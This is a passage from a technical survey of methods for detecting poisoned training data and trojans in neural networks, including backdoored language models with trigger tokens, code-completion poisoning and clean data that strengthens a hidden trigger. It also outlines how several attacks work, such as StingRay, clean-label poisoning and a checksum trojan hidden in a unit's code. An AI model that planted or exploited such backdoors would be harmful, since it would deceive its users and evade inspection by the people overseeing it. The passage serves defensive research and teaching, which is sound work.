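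An Apple accessibility team used Symphony to examine its screenshots of icons. The team's participant expected duplicates because the team collected the images automatically, but believed its precautions prevented the same icon from appearing in both the training and test sets. Grouping the duplicates by set showed that many icons were in both. The participant concluded that they "were cheating learning on samples we test for" and selected the duplicates to remove from the test set.

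This overlap was an accident, but the same view could help find poisoned examples. If an attacker made the poisoned signs by copying pictures already in the dataset, the list would show each one beside its original, with a different label. The activations should come from a network trained on other data, since a trojaned network may produce very different activations for the original and the copy.

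### Comparing clean and poisoned data

A model's owner may also want to know what an attack could do before one happens. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that attacks the owner's model and shows the results. The attacker picks one target, such as a particular email, and adds poisoned examples, without using a trigger, until the retrained model misclassifies that target.

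The tool includes two attacks. The first finds the target's nearest neighbour in the other class and adds an example halfway between them if the model assigns it to the class the attacker wants. It then retrains the model and repeats this until the target changes class. The second, called StingRay, copies a nearby example from the other class and randomly alters its less important features.

The user starts with a table of every training example. The table shows how far each example is from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to the other, and how many poisoned examples each attack would need to flip it. A red bar marks an example an attacker could flip with poison amounting to less than 5% of the training set. Yellow means 5% to 20%, and green means more than 20%, an amount that would probably attract attention.

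Clicking on an example opens several linked views. One compares the model's accuracy before and after the attack, and another is a t-SNE chart that includes the poisoned examples. The user can also see which other examples moved across the decision boundary and how the features of the poisoned examples differ. A network diagram connects the target to its nearest neighbours and to the poisoned examples around it.

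In one case study, the model distinguished 200 handwritten sixes from 200 eights. The hardest image to attack with StingRay required only 14 poisoned images, or 3.5% of the dataset. Attacking it barely changed the model's overall performance and didn't change how the model classified any other image. In another case study, a spam filter was trained on 400 emails. An attack on one email added 51 poisoned emails and raised the number of spam emails the filter missed from 16 to 30. An attack on a different email needed only 29 poisoned emails and did almost as much damage.

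Calculating these values took about 15 minutes for 400 examples, because the program has to attack every one. At that rate, the 26,640 clean German traffic signs would take about 17 hours, but the actual time would probably be much longer because each retraining would also be slower. The dots on the chart start to overlap above about 1,000 examples, and the network diagram can show at most 100. The tool treats the data it loads as clean, so it can show an owner where to be careful but can't find poison that is already there.

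GraphLeak is a more recent and simpler tool for comparing clean and poisoned data. The security engineer Maria Khodak presented it in her talk *Poison in the Wires* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025). The user loads a dataset as a CSV or JSON file, and the tool draws it as a network. Switching between the clean and poisoned versions shows how the poison changes the network's structure. The idea came from noticing that training data resembled a graph, according to another conference's description of *Poison in the Wires* (No Hat, 2025). GraphLeak may be useful for teaching, but an inspector rarely has a clean version to compare with. Neither conference's description reports a test with users.

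### An inspection of the traffic signs

The German traffic sign dataset has 360 poisoned images labelled as 120 km/h speed limits. Suppose it also has 900 genuine 120 km/h signs, and an inspector examines it without knowing about the poison.

The inspector trains a network on the untrusted data, records its activations and plots a projection of them for each class. Most classes form a single cloud of dots. The 120 km/h class forms a large cluster, a smaller one and a few dots off to one side. The inspector first opens the images behind the few stray dots and finds genuine 120 km/h signs photographed at dusk. The smaller cluster contains stop and yield signs, each with a yellow square.

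It can help to make a second chart using a network trained on other pictures, as DataDebugger did for the clothing. That network has never learned the trigger, so the poisoned stop signs should lie among the ordinary stop signs and stand out by their colour. The second chart may also show poisoned images that the first one missed.

A careless annotator could have produced the wrong labels, so the inspector checks for a trojan by pasting yellow squares onto clean images of stop signs and running them through the trained network. If the network now classifies the signs as 120 km/h, and squares of another colour don't have this effect, the yellow square is very likely the trigger. The inspector should then search every class for yellow squares, since the attacker may have chosen more than one target class.

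Next, the inspector decides whether to delete the poisoned images or correct their labels. Deleting them removes very little data. Correcting them keeps the images and might train the network to ignore the square, but someone has to choose the right class for each of the 360 images, and any mistake could leave some poison in the data.

The inspector then trains a new network from scratch, because further training of the old one could leave part of the trojan in place. The new network has to pass tests on both clean images and images with the yellow square. Even if it does, the inspector should redraw the charts in case a second trojan with a different trigger remains.

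### Where the inspection can go wrong

The first danger is that a t-SNE chart can misrepresent which images are similar. t-SNE converts the distances between images into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves the dots until the chart gives similar probabilities. Two dimensions can't preserve all these relationships, so some neighbours end up far apart and some unrelated images close together. The size of a cluster and the width of the gap around it also mean little.

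Xiang and colleagues measured this distortion with a score that runs from −1, for an image that seems to lie in the wrong class, to 1, for one at the centre of its own class. Their chosen sampling method changed the scores for the digits by an average of 0.01, while projection changed them by 0.45. For the clothing, the changes were 0.01 and 0.48. An inspector should therefore redraw the chart with different settings and measure the distances between the original activations before trusting a cluster.

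A cluster can also reflect a real difference in the data other than poisoning. In the Symphony study, the accessibility team found a loose group of icons with different labels. The icons turned out to be PNG files from the test set, while every training image was a JPEG. Colouring the dots by file type, date or source can quickly reveal this kind of cause.

DataDebugger's outlier score also depends on which network produces the activations for the chart. If the trojaned network itself is used, a poisoned stop sign's neighbours would mostly be other poisoned signs and genuine 120 km/h signs. These all have the same label as the poisoned sign, so its score would be close to zero and the sampling would give it no priority. With a network trained on other pictures, most of the neighbours would be correctly labelled stop signs, and the score would be close to 1.

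Sometimes a chart correctly groups the poisoned pictures, but a person looking at them still can't see the trigger. Signs with a faint trigger look like ordinary signs, especially as thumbnails. Subtracting the average picture of the rest of the class from the cluster's average picture, then increasing the contrast, may reveal a pattern that is always in the same place. This won't help much if the trigger moves or varies between pictures.

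Clean-label poisoning makes both the outlier score and the relabelling useless. If the yellow squares were on genuine 120 km/h signs, the inspector could still notice that hundreds of them have the same sticker, but there might be nothing to notice if the trigger were also faint.

Finally, a reviewer may stop too early. The expert using DataDebugger stopped when the chart and the number of changed labels had mostly stopped changing, but about 9,400 labels were still wrong. That many errors may be acceptable when training a clothing classifier, but even a handful of leftover poisoned images can keep a trojan working.

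A random sample of the remaining images can easily miss a few poisoned ones. If ten poisoned images remain among 27,000, a sample of 300 has an 89% chance of containing none of them. The reviewer would have to check about 7,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Once the reviewer knows the trigger, testing the retrained network with it is much quicker.

### How much the tools help

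Most of the evidence comes from case studies. One expert already working with the researchers produced DataDebugger's clothing results, including the comparison with automatic selection. Ma and colleagues interviewed four specialists, one of them a collaborator, in a session of about an hour and a half. The specialists liked the tool, but during the first hour they often needed the charts explained again. Bäuerle and colleagues watched three Apple teams think aloud as they used Symphony for an hour each. The teams found real faults in their own data, but the study had no comparison group to show what they would have found without the tool.

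*Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) includes a small comparison of its tool, Reweighter, with DataDebugger. Reweighter gives a training example more weight if it improves the model's performance on a small validation set, and less if it hurts performance. The user corrects the validation set and marks training examples as good or bad. Four experts cleaned the clothing data with both tools, two starting with each. They took an average of 0.57 hours with Reweighter and 1.49 hours with DataDebugger, and the resulting classifiers were about 75% accurate with either tool, up from 71.9%.

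The same four experts had helped develop Reweighter, and nobody worked without a visual tool, so the comparison can't show how much visualisation itself helps. Reweighter would also be a weak defence against trojans. Poisoned examples barely affect accuracy on clean images, so Reweighter would do little to reduce their weight.

Researchers have run user studies on finding trojans in finished models, but for data inspection the nearest controlled comparison concerns ordinary prediction errors. Chen, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *AnchorViz*, introduced a tool for finding texts that a classifier gets wrong. Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) reported two user studies of it in a longer *AnchorViz* paper. The user places "anchors" on a ring, each defined by a few example texts or a list of words, and every text moves towards the anchors it resembles. If sₖ is a text's similarity to anchor k,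 and Vₖ is that anchor's position, the text's position is

Σₖ (sₖ / Σⱼ sⱼ) Vₖ

A text equally similar to two anchors lies midway between them. The directions on this chart have meanings the user chose, unlike those on a t-SNE chart. In an example from Suh and colleagues, a food blogger is building a classifier for recipe pages. Catering pages also appear near an anchor made from restaurant menus, and the colours of their dots show that the classifier has mistaken some of them for recipes.

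In the first study, participants looked for errors in a fixed, partly built classifier. They found more errors with AnchorViz than with automatic selection of texts, either at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. The texts found using anchors were also more likely to involve a concept that the classifier had no way to recognise. The second study was a controlled experiment in which participants built a classifier from scratch. With AnchorViz, they reached similar accuracy to that of uncertainty sampling and keyword search, but needed fewer labels. Most participants preferred AnchorViz, and a few wanted both approaches.

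These results are encouraging for poisoned text with wrong labels. In the film reviews where the attacker had labelled positive reviews as negative, an anchor made from words such as "good" and "fun" would pull positive reviews together, and the colours would show which ones had negative labels. A person checking the data would not need to know the trigger word. But AnchorViz's participants were looking for mistakes they could recognise by reading the text, and a clean-label poisoned review contains no such mistake.

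## Tracing a known misbehaviour back to the training data

An inspector can rank outliers without having seen the model make an error. After seeing one, such as the stop sign that a car read as a 120 km/h speed limit, the inspector can look for the training examples that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) points out that an owner who recorded where each example came from can trace the poisoned ones to an unreliable supplier or a breached server, which may show how the attacker got in. False positives matter more in this kind of tracing, because they can lead to false accusations. Without the training data, the inspector has to scan the finished model instead.

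A practical method for tracing a misbehaviour to the training data has to avoid most retraining and account for poisoned examples working as a group. Deleting one image at a time and retraining to see whether the network still misreads the sign would mean training 27,000 networks for the German traffic signs. Those networks would probably all still misread it, because the other 359 poisoned images would keep the trojan working.

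### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss L over n training examples. Now give one training example, z, slightly more weight. The influence of z is the rate at which this changes the loss on a test input, z_test:

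I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The factors are easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, with one number for each parameter. It is large for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers can have a lot of influence.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks parameter changes that would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data and enlarges those that would barely affect it.
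- ∇L(z_test, θ̂) converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the loss on the test input.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient.

Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, so the test loss changes by about −I/n.

The estimate can be close, as an example with a one-parameter model shows. Suppose the model predicts a single number for 100 training values, and its loss is half the squared error. The best prediction is their average, say 10. If one of the values is 110, the gradient of its loss is 10 − 110 = −100, and the Hessian is 1. Removing that value should therefore change the prediction by about −100/100 = −1, to 9. The actual average of the remaining 99 values is 8.99.

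To trace the misread stop sign, the inspector calculates the test loss with the wrong answer, "120 km/h", as the label. Training examples with a strongly negative influence then make this answer more likely. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

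Including the Hessian can change whether a training image appears helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. Without H⁻¹ in the formula, every training seven seemed to help the model recognise a test seven, but many turned out to be harmful once it was included. On a similar model for all ten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of removing images and retraining.

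### Why gradient scores are costly and noisy

Like DUTI, influence functions assume a training objective with a single minimum. Deep networks don't have one, but Koh and Liang still got useful estimates for an image network.

The calculation also requires a lot of computation. With p parameters, forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, and for a million parameters p³ alone is 10¹⁸. Koh and Liang avoid the inversion by estimating H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once for each test input, using many steps that each take about as much computation as one gradient. They then need only one dot product for each training example.

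Even this requires a gradient for every training example. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that one full gradient takes up 25.1 GB for a language model with seven billion parameters, so storing the gradients of 5,000 examples would take about 125 terabytes. Some methods compress the gradients or compute them only for a small set of added parameters, but the results can still be noisy. The effect of one example is spread thinly over billions of weights, and short responses produce larger gradients than long ones, so an example's score may partly reflect the length of its response.

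Poisoning adds another difficulty because each poisoned example has little effect by itself. When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs, they gave up after running the calculation for 15 days on four graphics processors.

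### Poison forensics

Shan and colleagues therefore search for groups of examples. Their method starts with all the training data under suspicion and repeatedly clears the innocent part:

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient of the network's last layer towards a "no knowledge" answer, which gives every class the same probability. This estimates how the network would change if it forgot the example.
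2. Use k-means to split the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make the network unlearn one cluster. This means training it further, towards the "no knowledge" answer on that cluster and towards the usual labels on all the other data.
4. Run the misread stop sign through the altered network. If the loss for the wrong answer has not risen, the cluster is innocent and the program discards it.
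5. Split the remaining examples again and repeat. When no further cluster can be split off or cleared, the remaining examples are the suspected poison.

Written out, step 4 clears a cluster if

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

where xₐ is the misread input, yₐ the wrong answer, F the original network and F⁻ the network after unlearning. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the loss for the wrong answer averaged 0.09 at first, 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 91%, 98% and 0.1%. Unlearning innocent data made the network more confident in the wrong answer, because poison then made up a larger share of what it had learned.

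Shan and colleagues tested six attacks, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each combination of attack and dataset. The table gives one dataset for each attack.

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, yellow square | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 min |
| Optimised trigger | Faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 min |
| Eyeglasses as trigger | Faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 min |
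| Bullseye Polytope, clean-label, no trigger | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 min |
| Witches' Brew, clean-label, no trigger | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 min |
| Clean-label with trigger | Malware | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 min |

The two attacks without a trigger make the model misclassify one chosen input. Clean-label poison lay closer to the clean data and took more rounds to isolate. Bullseye Polytope took 10.7 rounds on average, compared with 3.2 for the yellow square. Spectral signatures, which don't use the misclassified input, found only 15.1% of the poisoned malware examples, and 2.1% of the examples they flagged were poisoned.

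The poisoned examples that the method missed did little harm. In the eyeglasses attack, removing them before training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 0.08 percentage points, while removing the same number of random poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02 points. Attempts to evade the method also weakened the attack. When the researchers altered the poison for the optimised trigger so that its gradients looked more like those of clean data, the ASR fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, but the method's recall fell only from 98.9% to 96.7%.

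These were excellent results in 2022, but the first three attacks in the table poisoned 10% of the data. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tested poison forensics with much less poison, on models that suggest the next lines of a program. They put 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones for most attacks, and 140 for one attack. Poison forensics missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack and the security flaw it planted.

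Their own method, CodeTracer, uses a separate language model instead of gradients. The model first describes the unsafe logic in the reported code. CodeTracer then retrieves the 500 training files most similar to that code, and the model judges whether each contains the same unsafe logic. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and cost about $0.33 per reported completion. In one test it also flagged 40 clean files, about twice the number of poisoned ones, but a person could read 60 files in an afternoon.

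CodeTracer finds files that resemble the bad output, but these aren't necessarily the files that caused it. In these experiments, resemblance was a good guide to the cause, since the attack success rate was 3% or less after Gao, Quan and colleagues removed the flagged files. The method would work poorly if the poisoned examples looked nothing like the behaviour they caused.

### Tracing through a language model's representations

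RepT, the method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, uses gradients of a language model's activations instead of its weights. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces a set of activations for each token. RepT gives every training example a signature made of two parts:

- the activations for the last token of the prompt, which serve as a summary of the input;
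- the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which describes how they would have to change to start producing that response.

RepT builds the same kind of signature for the bad output and ranks the training examples by how closely their signatures match it in direction. It takes both parts of the signature from a single layer, normally the one whose activations differ most from those of the previous layer. A signature for the seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 KB instead of 25.1 GB.

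To test RepT on a trojan, Li and colleagues took 5,000 instruction-response pairs and poisoned 5% of them. They put the trigger "TY" at the start of each poisoned prompt and changed the sentiment of its response. After further training on this data, three language models misbehaved on at least 99.2% of new prompts containing the trigger.

For every model, at least 99.7% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned. A random ranking would give 5%. The gradient methods were barely better than chance, at 7.7% or less. With influence functions, between 4.2% and 5.8% of the top-ranked examples were poisoned. In a separate test on harmful training examples, RepT took 0.37 hours and influence functions took 20.11 hours.

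RepT can also show which words in a training example mattered. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on false statements that used "Na", the symbol for sodium, instead of "Ag", the symbol for silver. When the model repeated the error, the scores highlighted "Na" in the training examples. For a trojan, this could help an inspector find what the poisoned examples have in common.

The "TY" test was fairly easy because an unusual token at the start of the prompt marked every poisoned example. Three of the same researchers later set a harder test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It used science questions and a trojan that needed both a trigger and a particular context. The data also included harmless examples that contained the trigger in other contexts and kept their correct answers. Matching examples by their activations alone flagged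 21% of these harmless examples, twice the rate of random selection. RepT also uses gradients, so this result doesn't show how well it would do.

A gradient method called TracIn did much better here, but only when the misbehaviour was defined by the wrong answer alone. TracIn compares the gradients of a training example and the bad output at several points during training. The researchers scored its rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.1 for a random one. TracIn scored 0.872 when they used only the model's score for the wrong answer, but 0.481 when they used the loss on the whole response, probably because each response also contained an explanation whose many tokens diluted the signal from the answer. Removing the top tenth of the answer-only ranking and retraining cut the ASR from 80.9% to about 5%.

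So the poor results of gradient methods in the RepT experiment don't mean that gradients are useless. An inspector should first decide which part of the output is wrong, measure that part, and then check the suspected training examples by removing them and retraining the model. The last step matters because a high score doesn't prove that an example is relevant. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions for language-model pretraining, points out that some earlier studies never checked whether the highest-scoring examples had the properties that mattered.

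### Using gradients as a filter

An owner who has seen a general problem, but no particular trigger, can compare the training data with a collection of bad outputs. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, do this to find ordinary-looking examples that make a language model less safe. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses the gradient of each layer into a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, then approximates the grid as the product of two lists, u and v, of 32 numbers each. The similarity between a training example and a bad output is

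s = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′), summed over the layers

where u and v belong to the training example and u′ and v′ to the bad output. The method leaves out the Hessian because it only has to rank the examples. It also uses only the last four blocks of layers, so the program doesn't have to calculate gradients for the rest of the network. With eight graphics processors, it handled 939,343 examples in about an hour.

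The researchers first tested the method on models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. The ROC-AUC for telling the two kinds of code apart was 0.865 for one model but 0.604 for the other, which is not much better than chance.

They then compared Tulu 3, a public training dataset, with 43,469 unsafe responses and removed the most similar fifth of the examples. A standard attack, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, succeeded 37% of the time against a model trained on the filtered data, compared with 47.7% for the full data. When a language model chose the fifth to remove by reading the text, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time. The gradients evidently reflected something that wasn't visible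 in the text. But nobody had planted a trojan in Tulu 3, and the filter removed about 188,000 examples, too many for a person to check.

GradSentry, which Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *GradSentry*, is designed for trojans and needs no bad output at all. It calculates each example's gradient for the model's output layer and asks how many directions the gradient is spread over. A standard decomposition gives the strength of each direction, σⱼ. GradSentry keeps the 16 strongest, converts them into shares pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ, and calculates the normalised entropy

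H̄ = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

The result is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. Two equally strong directions give 0.25. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because each one trains the model on both the normal task and the trojan. GradSentry looks for a gap between low and high scores and removes every example above it.

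The GradSentry experiments covered four kinds of trigger on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the data poisoned. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate after training was zero. It also found every poisoned example at poison rates from 1% to 90%, where methods based on clustering often failed. But on one of the four datasets, the reported scores imply that more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean.

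All of these attacks made the model add the same invitation to click on a malicious link. As Reddy and colleagues note, GradSentry targets trojans with an explicit trigger and a fixed response, so its perfect recall may not extend to subtler behaviour.

### When clean examples strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can strengthen the effect of poison, although people normally expect it to dilute the poison or make no difference. They trained a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples in which a user with a particular name asked for a list of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists, which contained no German words. A model trained only on these examples never answered in German.

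The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users. The new model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger name appeared in a question, and never when it didn't. Training on only the poisoned examples for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

The pattern also appeared with harmful behaviour and with images. In one experiment, 6.7% of answers to prompts with the trigger were misaligned after training on the poisoned examples alone, compared with 15.7% when clean examples were mixed in. In a small digit classifier, adding clean data raised the trigger's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits the researchers had not poisoned. On the digits they had poisoned, the trigger worked almost every time with or without the extra clean data, so the clean data spread the trojan to other digits but did not create it.

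Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. The two always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data can't show which one predicts the hidden behaviour. Training favours small changes to the model, and linking the behaviour to the task takes a smaller change because the task is the stronger feature. The behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour, so the trigger becomes the better explanation. Correctly labelled stop signs have the same effect in the traffic-sign attack.

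This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean ones. The language-model experiments also used only two small models, but they show that judging examples one at a time can understate what a dataset will teach. A buyer might train a model on a supplier's data, find nothing wrong, and then activate the trojan by mixing that data with their own. CodeTracer's approach would have little evidence to use, since nothing in the number lists resembles an answer in German. GradSentry also scores each example separately, and number lists are very different from the poison in its tests.

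Tracing the behaviour after training avoids part of this problem, because the model has already learned from the whole mixture. But the results could be misleading in another way, since removing the clean number lists would also weaken the trojan. An influence score might therefore flag the lists as a cause, and poison forensics might fail to rule them out.

An inspector should therefore test a model trained on the full mixture and compare its behaviour with and without any feature that appears in only one source, such as a name or a template. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before combining data from different sources, but have not tested whether this works.

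## Simulating trojans in a small network

An inspector who has only a finished model needs to know what a trojan changes inside it. Studying this in full-size networks is slow, because each variation of the attack requires another training run, which can take hours or days. The Neural Network Calculator, a web page from NIST, trains a network of a few dozen units in seconds. Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski built it on TensorFlow Playground, a page where people can watch a small network learn, and describe how in *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks* (2020).

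The data are orange and blue dots on a square, and the network learns to predict a dot's colour from its position. The user picks one of four layouts, such as a blue disc inside an orange ring or two interlocking spirals, and can add one of nine trojans. Each trojan is a patch of dots with the wrong colour, for example a small orange disc in the middle of the blue disc. The network can have up to six hidden layers of eight units.

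The memory buttons work like those on a pocket calculator: MS stores, MR recalls, M+ adds, M− subtracts and MC clears. One set of buttons is for datasets and another is for the network's weights. A user can train a network on dots with a trojan, store the network, switch to clean dots, recall the network and measure its response to them. Another function averages several trained networks.

### Counting on/off patterns

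The calculator counts a unit as on (1) if its output is positive and off (0) otherwise, so a layer of two units has four possible patterns (00, 01, 10 and 11). For each class, the calculator runs all the dots of that class through the network and makes a histogram of how often each pattern occurs in each layer.

Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2021), in *Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks Using Interactive Simulations*, argue that a network needs more capacity to learn its classes plus a trojan than to learn the classes alone. A trojaned network should therefore make fuller use of its patterns. They measure inefficiency, which is high when a class uses few of the patterns available to it.

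In the ideal case, each class has an equal share of the patterns and uses them all equally often. With m classes and n patterns, each pattern in a class's share then has a probability of m/n. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions, measures how far the real histogram is from this ideal:

D = Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of the class's dots that produce pattern i, and pᵢ is the ideal share. To use this formula, the program would have to decide which patterns belong to which class. The formula also breaks down if a class uses a pattern that the ideal gives to another class, because pᵢ is then zero. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid both problems by setting pᵢ to m/n for every pattern that occurs:

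D̂ = Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ − log₂(m/n), summed over the patterns that occur

The first term is the negative of the entropy, H, which measures how widely and evenly the dots are spread over the patterns. The formula is therefore the same as D̂ = log₂(n/m) − H. For two classes and four patterns, log₂(n/m) is 1, which gives these values:

| How one class's dots use the four patterns | H | D̂ |
|---|---|---|
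| All produce the same pattern | 0 | 1 |
| 75% produce one pattern, 25% another | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Two patterns, equally often | 1 | 0 |
| Three patterns, equally often | 1.58 | −0.58 |

Suppose every blue dot produces the pattern 10 in a clean network, but a quarter of them produce 11 in a network trained with an orange patch in the blue region. The blue class's inefficiency then falls from 1 to 0.19. A negative value means the class uses more than its share of the patterns, so the layer may be too small for the data.

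The simpler formula ignores which patterns a class produces. If both classes always produced the pattern 10, each would have an inefficiency of 1, although that layer couldn't distinguish them. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the network is well trained, which should rule this out. The simpler formula saves memory because the program only stores patterns that occur. For ten classes and 100 layers of 100 units, a full set of histograms would take about 10³³ bytes.

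### Turning the measure into a detector

The detector compares a clean network with a trojaned one, using clean dots for both. For each class and layer, it calculates

Δ = D̂(clean network) − D̂(trojaned network)

A positive Δ for blue and a negative Δ for orange suggest a trojan that turns blue dots orange. The opposite signs suggest a trojan that turns orange dots blue, and two positive values suggest trojans in both classes. If both values are close to zero, the detector's result is inconclusive.

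Whether two inefficiency values are too close to tell apart depends on how much inefficiency varies without a trojan. Its standard deviation averaged about 0.1 when Bajcsy and colleagues generated new dots from the same layout, and up to 0.46 when they retrained the network from different random weights.

They then tested the detector on networks with six hidden layers of eight units. With an orange disc inside the blue one, Δ was at least 0.454 for blue and at most −0.702 for orange, which correctly indicates a trojan that turns blue dots orange. Using a disc 2.25 times as large multiplied Δ by an average of 2.37 for blue and 2.24 for orange, so Δ grew roughly in proportion to the trojan's size.

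The trojan's position also mattered. Moving a square trojan from the blue region to the orange one reversed the signs of Δ in almost every layer, as the rule predicts. Shifting another square within its region made the data too hard for the network, whose accuracy was still well below 100% after more than 2,000 passes through the data. Some inefficiencies were also negative. An attacker therefore has to choose a trojan that the network can learn without losing accuracy.

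On the spirals, the detector correctly identified a trojan that affected only blue dots, with Δ above 0.48 for blue and below −0.769 for orange. When both colours had trojans, the lowest values were −0.034 and 0.035. Bajcsy and colleagues infer that both classes probably contain this trojan, but values this small also fit their "not detectable" category.

Even the correct results may be unreliable. A Δ of 0.454 is about as large as the variation from retraining alone. If the two networks are trained independently, the standard deviation of the difference between them could reach √2 × 0.46, or about 0.65. The larger disc is easier to distinguish from this variation, but for weaker trojans a user would have to train each kind of network many times and compare the averages. Random noise in the data also lowers inefficiency, so a drop doesn't necessarily come from a trojan.

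### Games and a playground for defences

Other simulations are meant mainly for teaching. *Game for Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Activation Clustering* (Dugan, Geyer and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates a game built around the clustering method for finding poisoned training data. According to O'Reilly (2019), players of IBM's "Guess the Backdoor" win by using the same method to uncover a classifier's trojan.

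*The Design and Development of a Game to Study Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) presents the Backdoor Game, in which players try to fool poisoned classifiers by uploading their own pictures of a trigger object. The researchers interviewed eight people who had tried an early version, then released the game to 68 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Players interacted with the objects in ways that were new to the researchers, who also recommended improvements to the game. The players' pictures could help researchers learn which objects make effective triggers outside the laboratory.

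In *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy and Bros (2024) extended the NIST calculator to trojans that an attacker plants in a model's code. In the version published in 2025, they call the result an educational tool and a playground for a game between attackers and defenders.

In this attack, the user trains a clean network, and the attacker then changes the function that each unit applies to its total input. The new code calculates a checksum from the digits of that input and flips the sign of the unit's output if the checksum matches a secret key. In one example, moving a dot by about 0.00000002 changed the checksum from 127 to the secret key, 150, and the network's answer changed from blue to orange. The weights and training data are clean, so an inspector would have to examine the code. Bajcsy and Bros also tried the reverse attack, training a network with the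 altered code and moving its weights into ordinary code, but the trojan didn't work. They note that hardware that stores numbers with fewer digits gives the attacker less room for such tiny changes.

The playground's defence counts the orange and blue training dots within a certain distance of a test dot, and changes the test dot's label if most of those training dots have the other colour. It chooses a distance that is common between dots of the same colour and rare between dots of different colours.

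This works only if the classes are well separated and the training labels are right. In some of the playground's layouts the classes aren't well separated, such as spirals, interleaved grids and noisy, overlapping classes. A slider can also poison the training data with wrong labels, so a test dot inside an orange patch would have mostly orange neighbours. Bajcsy and Bros don't report how many wrong labels the vote corrected.

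### From dots to traffic signs

Some lessons from the small networks should apply to larger ones. Bajcsy and colleagues found that information about the classes was spread over several layers, and that the last layers carried less information about the trojan. A detector should therefore compare many layers. It also has to allow for chance, because a network can learn the same data in many different ways.

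The detector is much harder to transfer because it needs a clean network for comparison, which an inspector rarely has. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest grouping many models by their inefficiencies to find the clean ones, but this requires a collection of similar models.

Using dots also makes the trojan unrealistically easy to detect. A dot's only feature is its position, so the trigger has to be a place on the square. Clean data include blue dots there, which the trojaned network misclassifies. An ordinary accuracy test could therefore reveal this trojan, though it can't reveal one triggered by a yellow square on a stop sign.

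A real classifier may also have hundreds of classes and take in millions of pixels. When a reviewer of the 2021 article asked for general guidelines on detecting trojans, Bajcsy and colleagues replied that they couldn't give any. They had no results yet on how detection changes with the number of classes.

Reese and colleagues describe a later attempt to apply the same idea to full-size traffic-sign classifiers from the TrojAI programme. The models used ResNet101, a common design for image networks. This "hierarchical" approach measures how fully each operation in the network uses its on/off patterns, then examines the results for the whole network, for parts of it and for single operations. One version of the measure is

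η = H / log₂ n

which is the entropy as a share of its maximum. In the four-pattern example, a class split 75% to 25% has an η of 0.81/2, or about 41%.

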